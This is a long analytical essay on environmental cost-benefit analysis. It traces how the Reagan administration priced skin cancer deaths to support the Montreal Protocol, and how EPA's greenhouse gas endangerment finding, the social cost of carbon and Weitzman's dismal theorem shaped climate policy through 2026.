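The reply on costs came from the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's small group of economists. Thomas Moore, one of its three members, wanted the cabinet's briefing paper to include a paragraph on costs and benefits, and he sent a draft. In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) put a dollar value on the skin cancer deaths that EPA forecast among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Dividing his totals by the number of deaths gives the last column.

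| Step | US deaths avoided | Value in 1987 dollars | Implied value per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20 percent cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | $1.34 million |
| Further 30 percent cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | $1.35 million |

Moore put the cost of the freeze and the 20 percent cut at no more than $13 billion, which made the benefits about 100 times the costs. At $1.34 million a death, preventing about 9,700 deaths would have covered that cost. The freeze and cut would have roughly broken even if EPA's forecast had been a hundred times too high.

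The further 30 percent cut, which divided the cabinet most, accounted for only 7 percent of the lives saved. Moore thought it was also justified, though by a much smaller margin, and pointed out that governments would review the science before making the cut.

Moore called his total a lower bound. It excluded cataracts, nonfatal cancers and every benefit unrelated to health. In talking points for the cabinet meeting, the Council described the possible effects on crops, the aquatic food chain and the climate as "potentially very large", but gave no figures for them. Moore assumed that people would not change their behaviour as the sunlight grew stronger.

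The count also covered only Americans. The budget office warned in its summary that developing countries would probably give little weight to the more common skin cancers, because darker skin protects against them. But officials feared that the exemptions those countries wanted could double the world's permitted production. The argument that worked best in Washington was therefore of little use with some of the governments whose cooperation mattered most. Negotiators instead offered them a grace period and planned trade restrictions against countries that stayed out of the treaty.

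### Deaths a lifetime away

Many of the people in Moore's count would die decades later, so his result depended heavily on how he treated the future. He gave neither his discount rate nor his starting value for a life, and called both standard. The budget office's usual rate at the time was 10 percent. Suppose a life is worth $3 million, the figure that EPA used the following year in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the full cost-benefit study behind the American rule on CFCs. A death sixty years away then counts for

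$3,000,000 / (1 + r)^60,

which is about $9,900 at 10 percent and $914,000 at the 2 percent that EPA chose. Moore could hardly have reached an average of $1.34 million at the budget office's rate. He must have used a much lower one, or a value of life that rose steeply over time.

Stephen DeCanio, who was a staff economist at Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers during the debate, argues in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that this was an ethical choice and that people in the administration recognised it as one. The principle was "intergenerational neutrality", which meant counting the interests of people not yet born equally with those of the living. Once officials accepted it, DeCanio writes, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation. The Council put the idea more cautiously in *Domestic Policy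 Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), its talking points for a June meeting with Reagan. It wrote that the living had a duty not to expose later generations to needless risk, and also a duty not to leave them a weaker economy.

Many economists reject special treatment for future generations. In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, Kip Viscusi objects that using lower discount rates for them produces inconsistent decisions, and he would discount all effects at the return on a riskless investment. For ozone, the dispute over the rate mattered less than DeCanio's account suggests. At 2 percent, EPA estimated that the benefits of a policy like the treaty were about 170 times its costs. At 6 percent, the cancer deaths avoided were still worth about 12 times the costs. At 10 percent, their value would have been much closer to the costs.

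### Hats and sunglasses

A skin cancer forecast depends on how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground and how much of it reaches people's skin. A government that only wants fewer cancers can reduce either. In May 1987 Hodel told the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee handling the issue, that one alternative to restricting CFCs was a public campaign promoting hats, sunglasses and sun cream.

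When the newspapers found out, environmental groups called for Hodel's resignation and nicknamed the idea the "Ray-Ban Plan". A White House official told reporters that it was "not a serious option", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*. TIME's *Environment* reports that Hodel retreated to saying it was only one of several options. His aides explained that he did not want Reagan, who generally disliked regulation, to be left with it as the only choice.

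As a response to skin cancer alone, Hodel's idea was less foolish than it sounded. The budget office had noted that changes in behaviour had already raised skin cancer rates and could lower them again. Later evidence supports this. *Ozone depletion, ultraviolet radiation, climate change and prospects for a sustainable future* (Barnes, Williamson and colleagues, 2019), written for the United Nations panel on the effects of ozone loss, reports that one person may receive a tenth of the average exposure and another ten times the average. It also finds sun-protection programmes highly cost-effective.

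The Council of Economic Advisers had prepared an answer for the same meeting that rested only on human welfare. People value being outdoors without elaborate protection, so having to cover up is itself a loss, one that Hodel had treated as minimal. If millions of people had to stay in the shade, the cancer figures would improve, but the country would be worse off.

This answer still covers only humans. As David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council told reporters, "animals, crops, fish and wildlife aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses". In experiments, ultraviolet light had damaged young fish, the larvae of shrimp and crabs, and the tiny plants at the base of the marine food web. It had also harmed three-quarters of the soybean varieties that scientists tested, cutting yields by as much as a quarter under light equivalent to a 16 to 25 percent loss of ozone. Sun cream, which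 could have offset much of the harm that Moore priced, would not have protected crops or marine life.

The cancer count thus made a poor policy look like a serious alternative, but only briefly. By June, when the Domestic Policy Council sent Reagan a list of decisions, the idea had been reduced to a passing reference to "potential non-regulatory options" that the cabinet might discuss later.

### What the other harms were worth

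By August 1988 EPA had put figures on some of the harms that Moore left out. The ranges below show present values for the United States, from the weakest to the strictest policy the agency considered.

| Benefit | Value |
|---|---|
| Skin cancers avoided | $1.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion |
| Cataracts avoided | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Crops spared ultraviolet damage | $8.6 billion to $27.7 billion |
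| Fish spared ultraviolet damage | $2.4 billion to $6.7 billion |
| Crops spared smog | $6.4 billion to $15.6 billion |
| Plastics that last longer | $0.8 billion to $3.6 billion |
| Ports spared a rise in sea level | $1.4 billion to $5.1 billion |

The last five rows total at most $59 billion, less than 2 percent of the figure for cancer. They are small largely because EPA had so little research to draw on. It based its estimate for fish on studies of anchovies and its estimate for direct crop damage on studies of soybeans. For rising seas, it counted major ports but not wetlands or beaches. It listed higher temperatures, forests and the wider marine ecosystem among the benefits it did not quantify, so they added nothing to the total.

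EPA recognized the scale of the physical threat. Without controls, it expected half or more of the ozone layer to be gone by the end of the twenty-first century, which would be a planetary disaster. Yet it valued the direct ultraviolet damage to American crops at less than $28 billion.

The economic case for the strictest policy depended heavily on cancer. The policy would have cost between $24 billion and $65 billion, and its benefits apart from cancer would have been $59 billion for the environment and a few billion for cataracts. Sceptics in the cabinet could have argued that the costs and benefits were about equal, and they would have had a strong case for waiting.

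### Were the cancer figures too high?

Moore's figure of 992,900 was less exact than it looked. A week before his memo, an EPA official's draft testimony included an estimate that a worldwide freeze would prevent 1.8 million American deaths. In December 1987 Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, said the treaty would prevent 3 million. The agency's 1988 analysis forecast 3.7 million deaths if nobody acted, and a later EPA estimate put the deaths avoided among Americans born between 1890 and 2100 at 2.3 million. The figures cover different policies and groups of people, but much of the variation came from different assumptions about how fast CFC use would grow.

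Critics from free-market think tanks thought all of them were inflated. An article from the Independent Institute argues that melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, comes mainly from UV-A, a longer-wave ultraviolet light that ozone does not absorb. The evidence on melanoma was unsettled in 1987, and the budget office noted that outdoor workers had lower rates than indoor workers. But EPA forecast about 890,000 extra melanomas, so even if all of them were fatal, excluding them would leave at least three-quarters of the 3.7 million deaths.

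Lieberman (2002), in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, argues that EPA was inconsistent in how it counted ozone's protection against ultraviolet light. The ozone in smog also blocks some of this light. When EPA tightened its limits on smog in the 1990s, it refused to count the extra skin cancers that would result. A federal court told the agency in 1999 that it had to consider them. In 2001 EPA replied that the effect was "too uncertain" and probably very small, and kept its standard. Yet the benefits it had claimed from protecting ozone in the stratosphere, as much as $32 trillion in one later analysis, depended on the same effect.

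Some of the difference is reasonable, since removing a little ozone from city air is a far smaller change than losing half the ozone layer. Still, the episode suggests that EPA demanded more certainty of the cancer forecast when the forecast was an argument against a rule. Lieberman adds that scientists never detected the large long-term increase in ultraviolet light that EPA had predicted. One would expect that if the treaty worked, and Barnes and colleagues credit the treaty with keeping increases outside the polar regions small.

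None of these objections comes close to the factor of a hundred by which Moore's first step could have been wrong. They do more to weaken the case for the further 30 percent cut, where the margin was smaller.

### Did the count carry the treaty?

The Council of Economic Advisers was sceptical at first. Its June talking points compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf, and said that the Council had come to support a strong treaty only after examining the data. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the Council's analysis dismayed the treaty's opponents and helped win over officials who had stayed out of the debate. The cabinet's summary of costs and benefits for Reagan relied on cancer deaths.

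Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June 1987 that he did not yet have the answers. Six days later he initialled the options that the State Department wanted, including the further 30 percent cut, which would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it. In the cabinet, only EPA and the State Department had supported that version. The National Security Archive infers that the economists' analysis must have played a major role, but concedes that what happened in those six days remains partly unexplained.

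Other pressures also favoured the treaty. George Shultz, the secretary of state, lobbied hard for it, and the Senate had passed a resolution supporting an automatic 50 percent cut. If the talks failed, Congress or the courts might force EPA to restrict American companies alone, which industry feared more than a treaty that also bound its foreign competitors. TIME suggests that the issue had also become personal for Reagan, whose doctors had removed a skin cancer from his nose in 1985.

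The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, uses the same comparison of costs and benefits to explain why the United States accepted the ozone treaty and rejected the climate treaty. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw, replying to him, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is such a reliable guide. The 1987 papers probably support a position between the two. The Clean Air Act and the lawsuit made some limit on CFCs probable whatever the economists found. The cancer count removed the objection that limits would cost too much, which probably helped most with the parts of the treaty that the law did not require.

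Little evidence suggests that the narrow count weakened the treaty. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to cut CFC use to half its 1986 level by 1998 and to freeze halons. EPA had originally wanted reductions of up to 95 percent, but the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union had resisted even the 50 percent cut. EPA estimated that a worldwide cut of 80 percent would have produced $56 billion more in net benefits than a cut of 50 percent, so concern about American skin cancer alone would have justified asking for a larger cut than the treaty required.

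### Controls that outgrew their reason

EPA made a more serious omission before it counted deaths, when it forecast changes in the atmosphere. The agency left the Antarctic hole out of its risk assessment because nobody knew what caused the hole. Its models showed ozone thinning gradually around the world, even though 40 to 50 percent of the ozone over Antarctica was already disappearing every spring. Thomas relied on these forecasts in December 1987, when he said that a 50 percent cut in ozone-depleting chemicals would keep ozone within its natural variation. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports that he had once called for a 95 percent cut, and that new research had changed his mind.

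In March 1988, a panel convened by NASA reported that ozone loss was worsening. EPA had no time to include the finding in its regulatory analysis, so the rule it issued in August was already out of date. In September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), Thomas called for a complete phase-out of CFCs. Scientists confirmed losses over the Northern Hemisphere in October, and NJIT dates an agreement between the United States and European countries on faster cuts to March 1989.

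The treaty allowed for such changes of mind. The April 1987 draft required governments to review the controls in 1990 and every four years after that. Before each review, a panel of scientists would report on the state of the ozone layer and on the "health, environmental and climatic effects" of changes in it. Under the final treaty, members could tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of the group's consumption. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every member without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify for itself.

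Members used the procedure almost at once. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Neither decision required a new estimate of American cancer deaths. The treaty limited tonnes of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each one destroys, and that measure followed the original danger closely. Cancer had been a reason to sign, but it was not the treaty's test of whether the controls were working.

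The results have been good. The international scientific assessment of October 2022 found the ozone layer on course to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. A 2024 study in *Nature Climate Change* found that atmospheric levels of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, the first generation of substitutes, had begun to fall sooner than expected.

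### The world avoided

Atmospheric scientists have since modelled what might have happened without the treaty. *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) presents a simulation in which CFC production grows by 3 percent a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065. Barnes and colleagues cite similar work in which the ultraviolet index, a scale on which 11 counts as extreme, passes 50 in the tropics. People there would have needed more protection than Hodel's hats and would have had to spend as little time outdoors as possible.

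CFCs also trap heat, thousands of times as much per tonne as carbon dioxide. Barnes and colleagues describe modelling in which ozone-depleting chemicals alone add more than 2°C of warming by 2070. The National Security Archive quotes a lower official estimate of 0.5 to 1°C by 2100.

The stronger ultraviolet light would have added to the warming by slowing plant growth. Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink*, estimated that by the end of this century plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon, or roughly thirty to seventy years of present fossil-fuel emissions. The extra carbon dioxide in the air would have raised temperatures by another 0.5 to 1°C.

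No one had put a monetary value on these effects in 1987, and EPA gave the warming itself no value in 1988. But the models describe an extreme case, because they assume that companies would have kept expanding production for decades while the ozone layer visibly failed. Without the treaty, governments would probably have acted later and more hastily, so the treaty deserves credit for preventing only part of this damage.

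The omission did not change the decision, because all of these harms had the same cause. Stopping CFC production to prevent cancers in Florida also protected plankton in the Southern Ocean.

### Substitutes that warmed the climate

Once industry had to choose replacements, it could address one harm without addressing the others. Early in 1987 EPA convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists to look for replacements, considering cost, safety and the effect on ozone. One of the panel's two favourites was a compound now known as HFC-134a. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and so do not deplete the ozone layer, which made HFC-134a an almost perfect replacement as far as skin cancer was concerned.

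HFC-134a also traps more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. EPA had listed "unknown environmental hazards" from substitutes among the costs it could not quantify, but the warming effect of these gases was not really unknown. Officials had written in the cabinet's briefing paper that CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases. If EPA had put a value on warming, it would have had a reason to compare the substitutes' warming effects before companies built factories and redesigned car air conditioners around HFC-134a.

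The mistake was limited. HFC-134a warms the climate much less than CFC-12, the refrigerant it replaced in cars, so the switch was still an improvement. But HFC use grew for years while alternatives that warm the climate even less received less attention.

In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to the Kigali Amendment, under which countries gradually reduce their production and use of HFCs. This required an amendment rather than an adjustment because HFCs were not on the treaty's list and do not deplete ozone. The Reagan cabinet had justified the treaty as a way to prevent skin cancer deaths, but governments were now using it to limit warming. The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

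## Climate change as an air pollutant with a price

Thermometers record global warming directly, but its extreme outcomes are speculative. Nobody can tell from past cases how likely greenhouse gases are to melt an ice sheet within a few lifetimes or ruin farming across whole regions. American officials recast the problem twice, with lawyers describing the gases as an air pollutant and economists describing the harm as an externality with a cost in dollars per tonne.

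### A pollutant by definition

In 2003 EPA refused a petition to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued that Congress had written the Clean Air Act to address local air pollution, not climate change. Massachusetts and other states sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four.

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that contributes to pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a legal analysis from Harvard, explains that the Supreme Court majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) found the Act's definition of an air pollutant "sweeping" and "unambiguous". The majority accepted that Congress might not have foreseen global warming, but thought it had used broad words so that the law would not become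 obsolete. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in dissent that this reading made everything airborne, "from Frisbees to flatulence", a pollutant.

The ruling left EPA with the scientific question of whether greenhouse gases endanger people. In December 2009 the agency found that six of them do. This *endangerment finding* obliged it to regulate, and it issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars the next year.

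Heatwaves, smog and rising seas were enough for EPA to act, so it did not have to prove that a catastrophe was possible or settle the hardest scientific disputes. But the extreme outcomes had no effect on how strict the standards were. The agency set them by what carmakers could build in time and at what cost, and no part of the calculation started from a temperature that the world should not exceed.

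The likely alternative in 2009 was no federal limit. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to cap national emissions, but it failed in the Senate in 2010.

### Permits for six million buildings

Another part of the same Act caused the trouble. Anyone who builds or expands a "major emitting facility" needs a permit, and Congress had set the threshold at 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. For sulphur dioxide, that threshold covers large factories. But a big coal-fired power station emits 250 tons of carbon dioxide in about a quarter of an hour, and office buildings and hotels can exceed the threshold just by heating their rooms.

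EPA believed that once it regulated greenhouse gases from cars, the permit rules applied automatically. It estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. A second programme, for operating permits, would grow from fewer than 15,000 sites to about 6.1 million and cost $21 billion a year to run. The agency therefore announced in 2010 that it would read the "100 tons" threshold as 100,000 tons for these gases.

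In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot rewrite a number in a statute. It concluded from the absurd results that Congress had never meant this programme to cover greenhouse gases. But it let EPA limit the gases from plants that already needed a permit for some other pollutant. Scalia, who wrote the opinion, noted that EPA had wanted to cover sources of 86 percent of the country's industrial greenhouse gases and could still cover sources of 83 percent. The poor fit between greenhouse gases and the statute had led to years of litigation and reduced EPA's intended coverage by three percentage points.

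The second defeat looked more serious. EPA's Clean Power Plan of 2015 set limits for power stations on the assumption that electricity companies would burn less coal and use more gas, wind and solar power. The Act allows limits based on the "best system of emission reduction", a phrase that officials had usually applied to equipment at a single plant. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court ruled that EPA needed clear authority from Congress for a decision of such economic and political weight, and did not have it. This requirement is known as the major questions doctrine. Kranz and colleagues stress that the judges did not question the endangerment finding in either case.

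The plan had never taken effect, because the Court had suspended it in 2016. It aimed to cut the power industry's carbon dioxide emissions to 32 percent below the 2005 level by 2030. The industry met that target by 2019, mostly because gas and renewable power had become cheap. The limits of the legal category therefore made no visible difference to emissions here, although EPA lost the means to require larger cuts than the market was already producing.

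### How long the finding lasted

In August 2025 EPA proposed to revoke the endangerment finding, giving legal reasons and arguing that the evidence of danger had become too uncertain. For the science it relied on a report by five outside researchers the Department of Energy had recruited. Environmental groups sued over how the department had set up the panel, and in January 2026 a federal court declared that the department had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership, according to the timeline kept by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP).

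EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 and dropped the scientific argument. The repeal ended every greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles but left the limits on ordinary pollutants in place. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* calls the repeal the largest deregulatory action in American history and claims savings of more than $1.3 trillion.

The final rule rejected treating climate change as air pollution under the Act. EPA now reads the Act as covering only pollution that harms people "through local or regional exposure", much as it had in 2003. This reading excludes greenhouse gases because they do harm by warming the whole planet. The agency added that under the old interpretation even water vapour might need regulating, an objection similar to Scalia's about Frisbees. It also calculated that emissions from American vehicles would add 0.037°C to global temperatures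 and 1.4 centimetres to sea levels by 2100, and called the effect trivial.

Kranz and colleagues think that the 2007 ruling already settles most of this. The majority in that case answered the point about small effects by saying that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time. But *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*, an analysis published by Georgetown's law school, points out that none of the five justices in that majority still serve, while three of the four dissenters do. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) thought the dispute would almost certainly reach the Supreme Court.

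States, cities, tribes and campaign groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* records that on 5 October 2026 the court refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the case or to put the case on hold, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. No court had ruled by then on whether the repeal was lawful.

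EPA then turned to power stations, having already proposed to find that their greenhouse gases do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution (EPA, 2025). On 14 September 2026, the agency's head signed a repeal of part of the carbon standards for these plants and proposed to remove the rest (EPA, *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*). Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges* that opponents had begun to file suits by early October, while the proposal was still open for public comment until 2 November.

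The finding lasted just over sixteen years. The poor fit between climate change and the category of air pollutant helped the agency that wanted to end it. The agency cited each awkward feature of the category as a reason to say that Congress had never intended it to cover climate change. If the courts agree that this is the best reading of the Act, a later administration would need a new law to restore the finding.

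A law written for the purpose has not been more durable, however. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included large subsidies for clean energy and a charge on methane from oil and gas. In 2025 Congress eliminated many of the subsidies and postponed the methane charge for ten years. The borrowed category lasted more than five times as long as much of that law. A change of government undid both, and it is hard to see what wording in 2009 would have prevented that.

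While EPA's authority over greenhouse gases stood, classifying them as air pollutants also let defendants in climate lawsuits argue that somebody was already handling the problem, which supporters of the classification did not want. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for the local costs of climate change, and the companies reply that the Clean Air Act leaves the subject to EPA. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) describes how the Justice Department has taken the companies' side, warning the Supreme Court that state judges would "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator". The same administration maintains in its rules that EPA has no power over these gases. Chemnick suggested in August that the White House might be holding back the power-station repeal until the Court had heard the case on 5 October, but the repeal came out three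 weeks before the hearing.

### What one more tonne costs

It is unhelpful to judge a rule about cars by the fraction of a degree of warming it prevents, because almost any single rule will look futile beside the whole climate. Economists instead put a dollar value on the damage done by one additional tonne of carbon dioxide, called the *social cost of carbon*. EPA had expected its 2024 car standards to prevent about 7 billion tonnes of emissions. At $190 a tonne, the agency's central figure from 2023, that reduction is worth about $1.3 trillion, roughly the saving EPA now claims for repealing all its vehicle standards.

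To estimate the figure, analysts

1. project population, income and emissions for the next two or three centuries;
2. use a climate model to turn those emissions into temperatures and sea levels;
3. use a *damage function*, an equation that links warming to losses in farming, health, property and so on, to put a dollar value on the harm in each year;
4. repeat the whole exercise with one extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted this year; and
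5. subtract the first set of losses from the second, discount each year's difference to the present, and add them up.

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so much of the damage comes late and the discount rate matters even more than it did for skin cancer. The official American estimates show the effect:

| Estimate, in dollars per tonne | 5% | 3% | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
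| Government working group, 2010 | 5 | 21 | 35 | | |
| Government working group, 2021 | 14 | 51 | 76 | | |
| EPA, 2023 | | | 120 | 190 | 340 |

(The first row is for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars, and the others are for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars.)

The central figure rose from $51 to $190 in two years. Newer science and economics raised the estimate at a 2.5 percent discount rate, which both sets of estimates include, by a little over half. The rest of the increase came from EPA's preference for a lower discount rate. The first Trump administration had lowered the figure to between about $1 and $7 by discounting at 3 and 7 percent and counting only damage inside the United States. In January 2025 the second Trump administration disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates.

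Even a price that was wrong by a factor of four gave climate damage more weight than it had before, when agencies often used zero. In 2006 the Department of Transportation set fuel-economy standards for light trucks and assigned no value to the carbon dioxide emissions they would prevent, arguing that estimates varied too widely. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in 2007 and held that the value was "certainly not zero". The working group's first estimates followed from that decision.

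### A catastrophe worth half a percent

Some of the early models included catastrophe in the price per tonne, though critics often assume that such a price leaves it out. How the models included it is more informative than an omission would have been.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for building models of the climate and the economy, published *Warming the World* with Joseph Boyer in 2000. They estimated that warming of 2.5°C would cost the United States 0.45 percent of its yearly income. Sunstein quotes their remark that the cost to Americans would be "close to zero" without catastrophic outcomes, so almost all of the 0.45 percent was an allowance for catastrophe.

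Drawing on a survey of experts, Nordhaus and Boyer put the chance of catastrophe at that temperature at 1.2 percent, and supposed that it would cost the United States 22.1 percent of its income. They then asked what share of income, *w*, Americans would give up for certain to be rid of the risk. People who dislike risk will pay more than the average loss. Economists measure that dislike with a number η (eta), and Nordhaus and Boyer set it at 4, which is high. In that case *w* solves

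(1 − w)^−3 = 0.988 + 0.012 × (0.779)^−3,

where 0.779 is the share of income left after the catastrophe. The answer is 0.44 percent.

The weak point is the assumption that a catastrophe could cost 22.1 percent of income but no more. If there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 90 percent, the right-hand side would rise by 0.001 × (0.1)^−3, or 1, and *w* would jump from 0.44 percent to 21 percent of national income. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 99 percent would have the same effect. The price therefore depends on whether that chance is one in a million or one in a hundred million, which no survey of experts can determine.

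### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman turned this difficulty into a general result, which he called the *dismal theorem*. Roughly, if losses have a fat tail and people are averse enough to ruin, the expected value of avoiding those losses is infinite unless the analyst limits how bad things can get.

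Take C to be consumption in the future as a fraction of consumption today. *Marginal utility* is the benefit of one more dollar, and it is larger for the poor than for the rich. The usual formula for it is C^−η. With η = 2, a person whose consumption has halved values an extra dollar four times as much as before. Leaving ordinary discounting aside, the number of dollars worth giving up today to have one more dollar for certain in the future is then

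the expected value of C^−η.

Marginal utility must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, because if it had a maximum, its expected value could never exceed that maximum. When there is no maximum, the expected value depends on how fast probability shrinks, compared with how fast marginal utility grows, as outcomes get worse. In a *thin-tailed* distribution, such as the bell curve, probability shrinks so fast that the worst outcomes add little to the expected value, whereas in a *fat-tailed* one it shrinks too slowly to offset the growth in marginal utility.

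An example with η = 2 shows how large the difference can be. Losses are measured in halvings of consumption, so two halvings leave a quarter. Both distributions below have a 90 percent chance of no loss and a 10 percent chance of at least one halving, so their central estimates are the same. In the thin-tailed case, the chance of at least *n* halvings is 1 in 10^(n²), which gives 1 in 10, 1 in 10,000, and 1 in a billion for one, two, and three halvings. In the fat-tailed case, it is 1 in 10n³, which gives 1 in 10, 1 in 80, and 1 in 270, and is still 1 in 10,000 at ten halvings. The last two columns show how many dollars it is worth giving up today for one dollar in the future, if no outcome can be worse than the one in the first column.

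| Worst outcome allowed | Consumption left | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 halving | 50% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 halvings | 25% | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| 5 halvings | 3% | 1.30 | 2.5 |
| 10 halvings | 0.1% | 1.30 | 123 |
| 20 halvings | 0.0001% | 1.30 | 15 million |
| No limit | | 1.30 | infinite |

With a thin tail, it makes no difference where the analyst stops. With a fat tail, the stopping point is the whole answer.

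Weitzman expected a fat tail because scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Even if the true distribution is thin-tailed, someone estimating its width from a few observations should give extreme outcomes more weight than the bell curve would. He was thinking mainly of *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He estimated, very roughly, a 5 percent chance that emissions would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C.

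He accepted that there must be some limit on the losses, which he compared to a value of statistical life for civilisation, and he did not conclude that governments should spend everything they have on the climate. He complained that economists had no good way to find that limit, and that the usual models hid the problem because they assumed thin tails or mild damages from the start.

### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

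Nordhaus answered within months in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but thought the theorem's conditions too special to justify abandoning ordinary analysis. Its assumption about marginal utility makes ruin infinitely bad, which implies that a society should give up nearly all its income to remove the slightest chance of ruin, from an asteroid for example, and no society behaves that way. He also objected that the theorem leaves out learning. Warming takes decades, so people would see a disaster developing and could cut emissions faster. He argued that a true catastrophe would require a very sensitive climate, damage that rose very steeply with temperature, and governments that failed to respond.

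The point about learning has partly held up. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from the 1.5 to 4.5°C it gave in 2013 to 2.5 to 4°C. That makes Weitzman's more extreme temperatures look less plausible. It is much less informative about how badly societies would cope with four or five degrees of warming. Learning also helps only if there is still time to act on it, and cutting emissions will not stop an ice sheet that has begun to collapse.

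Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made a different reply in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). He saw no reason to believe that marginal utility is unlimited, and showed that if it has a ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may put more probability on outcomes that are very bad but not extreme. He also noted that nuclear war and engineered germs might have fat tails too, and that a society willing to give up a third of its income to avoid each of several catastrophes could not afford to avoid them all.

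A ceiling does make the theorem's result much less extreme. World income is around $24,000 a head, adjusted for local prices, and five halvings would leave about $2 a day, which is below the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. If income fell much further, people would starve, and it would make little sense to keep calculating the value of an extra dollar to them. If the table stops at five halvings, the total is 2.5 for the fat tail and 1.3 for the thin one. That difference is large for a government, but far from infinite. The calculation still doesn't include a value for the deaths themselves.

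Pindyck sharply criticised Weitzman's mathematics but agreed with him that the official price per tonne left out the risk of catastrophe. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013) he called the models behind the price "close to useless", because their damage functions had no real basis and they gave no information about the chance of catastrophe, which he thought mattered most. He still favoured a carbon tax, as a form of insurance.

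### Why ozone was easier

If pricing hid the catastrophe, it might explain why governments have done so much less about the climate than about ozone. The simpler explanation is the one that Sunstein gives, national costs and benefits. His figures for the Montreal Protocol and for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which richer countries promised to limit greenhouse gases, are in billions of dollars:

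| | Montreal, for the US | Kyoto, for the US | Kyoto, for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 | 96 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 | 217 to 338 |
| Benefits to the US of acting alone | 1,373 | 0 | |

The Montreal column comes from EPA's count of skin cancers and cataracts, and the other columns come from Nordhaus and Boyer. They expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it required small cuts and placed no limits on China or India. They also expected the two largest emitters to lose little from 2.5°C of warming, with losses of 0.45 percent of income for the United States and 0.22 percent for China, compared with 3.9 percent for Africa and 4.9 percent for India.

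Sunstein adds that a global market in emission permits would have cut the cost to the world from $217 billion to $59 billion, and the cost to the United States from $325 billion to $91 billion. Kyoto would then have passed the test for the world as a whole, with benefits of $96 billion. It would still have failed for the United States, where costs would have been more than seven times the benefits. On these figures, counting only Americans weakened the case for the treaty more than the method of pricing did.

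That does not fully vindicate the method. The benefits in the table are based on a catastrophe that costs at most 22.1 percent of income. Adding the one-in-a-thousand chance of a 90 percent loss raises the American figure for climate damage nearly fifty-fold. If Kyoto had reduced that danger in proportion, its benefit to the United States would have been well above $325 billion. Sunstein concedes that attention to catastrophe "would certainly alter the calculation" but does not pursue the point. In a reply published with his article, Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan thought that Americans were more likely to act if they saw climate policy as insurance against catastrophe.

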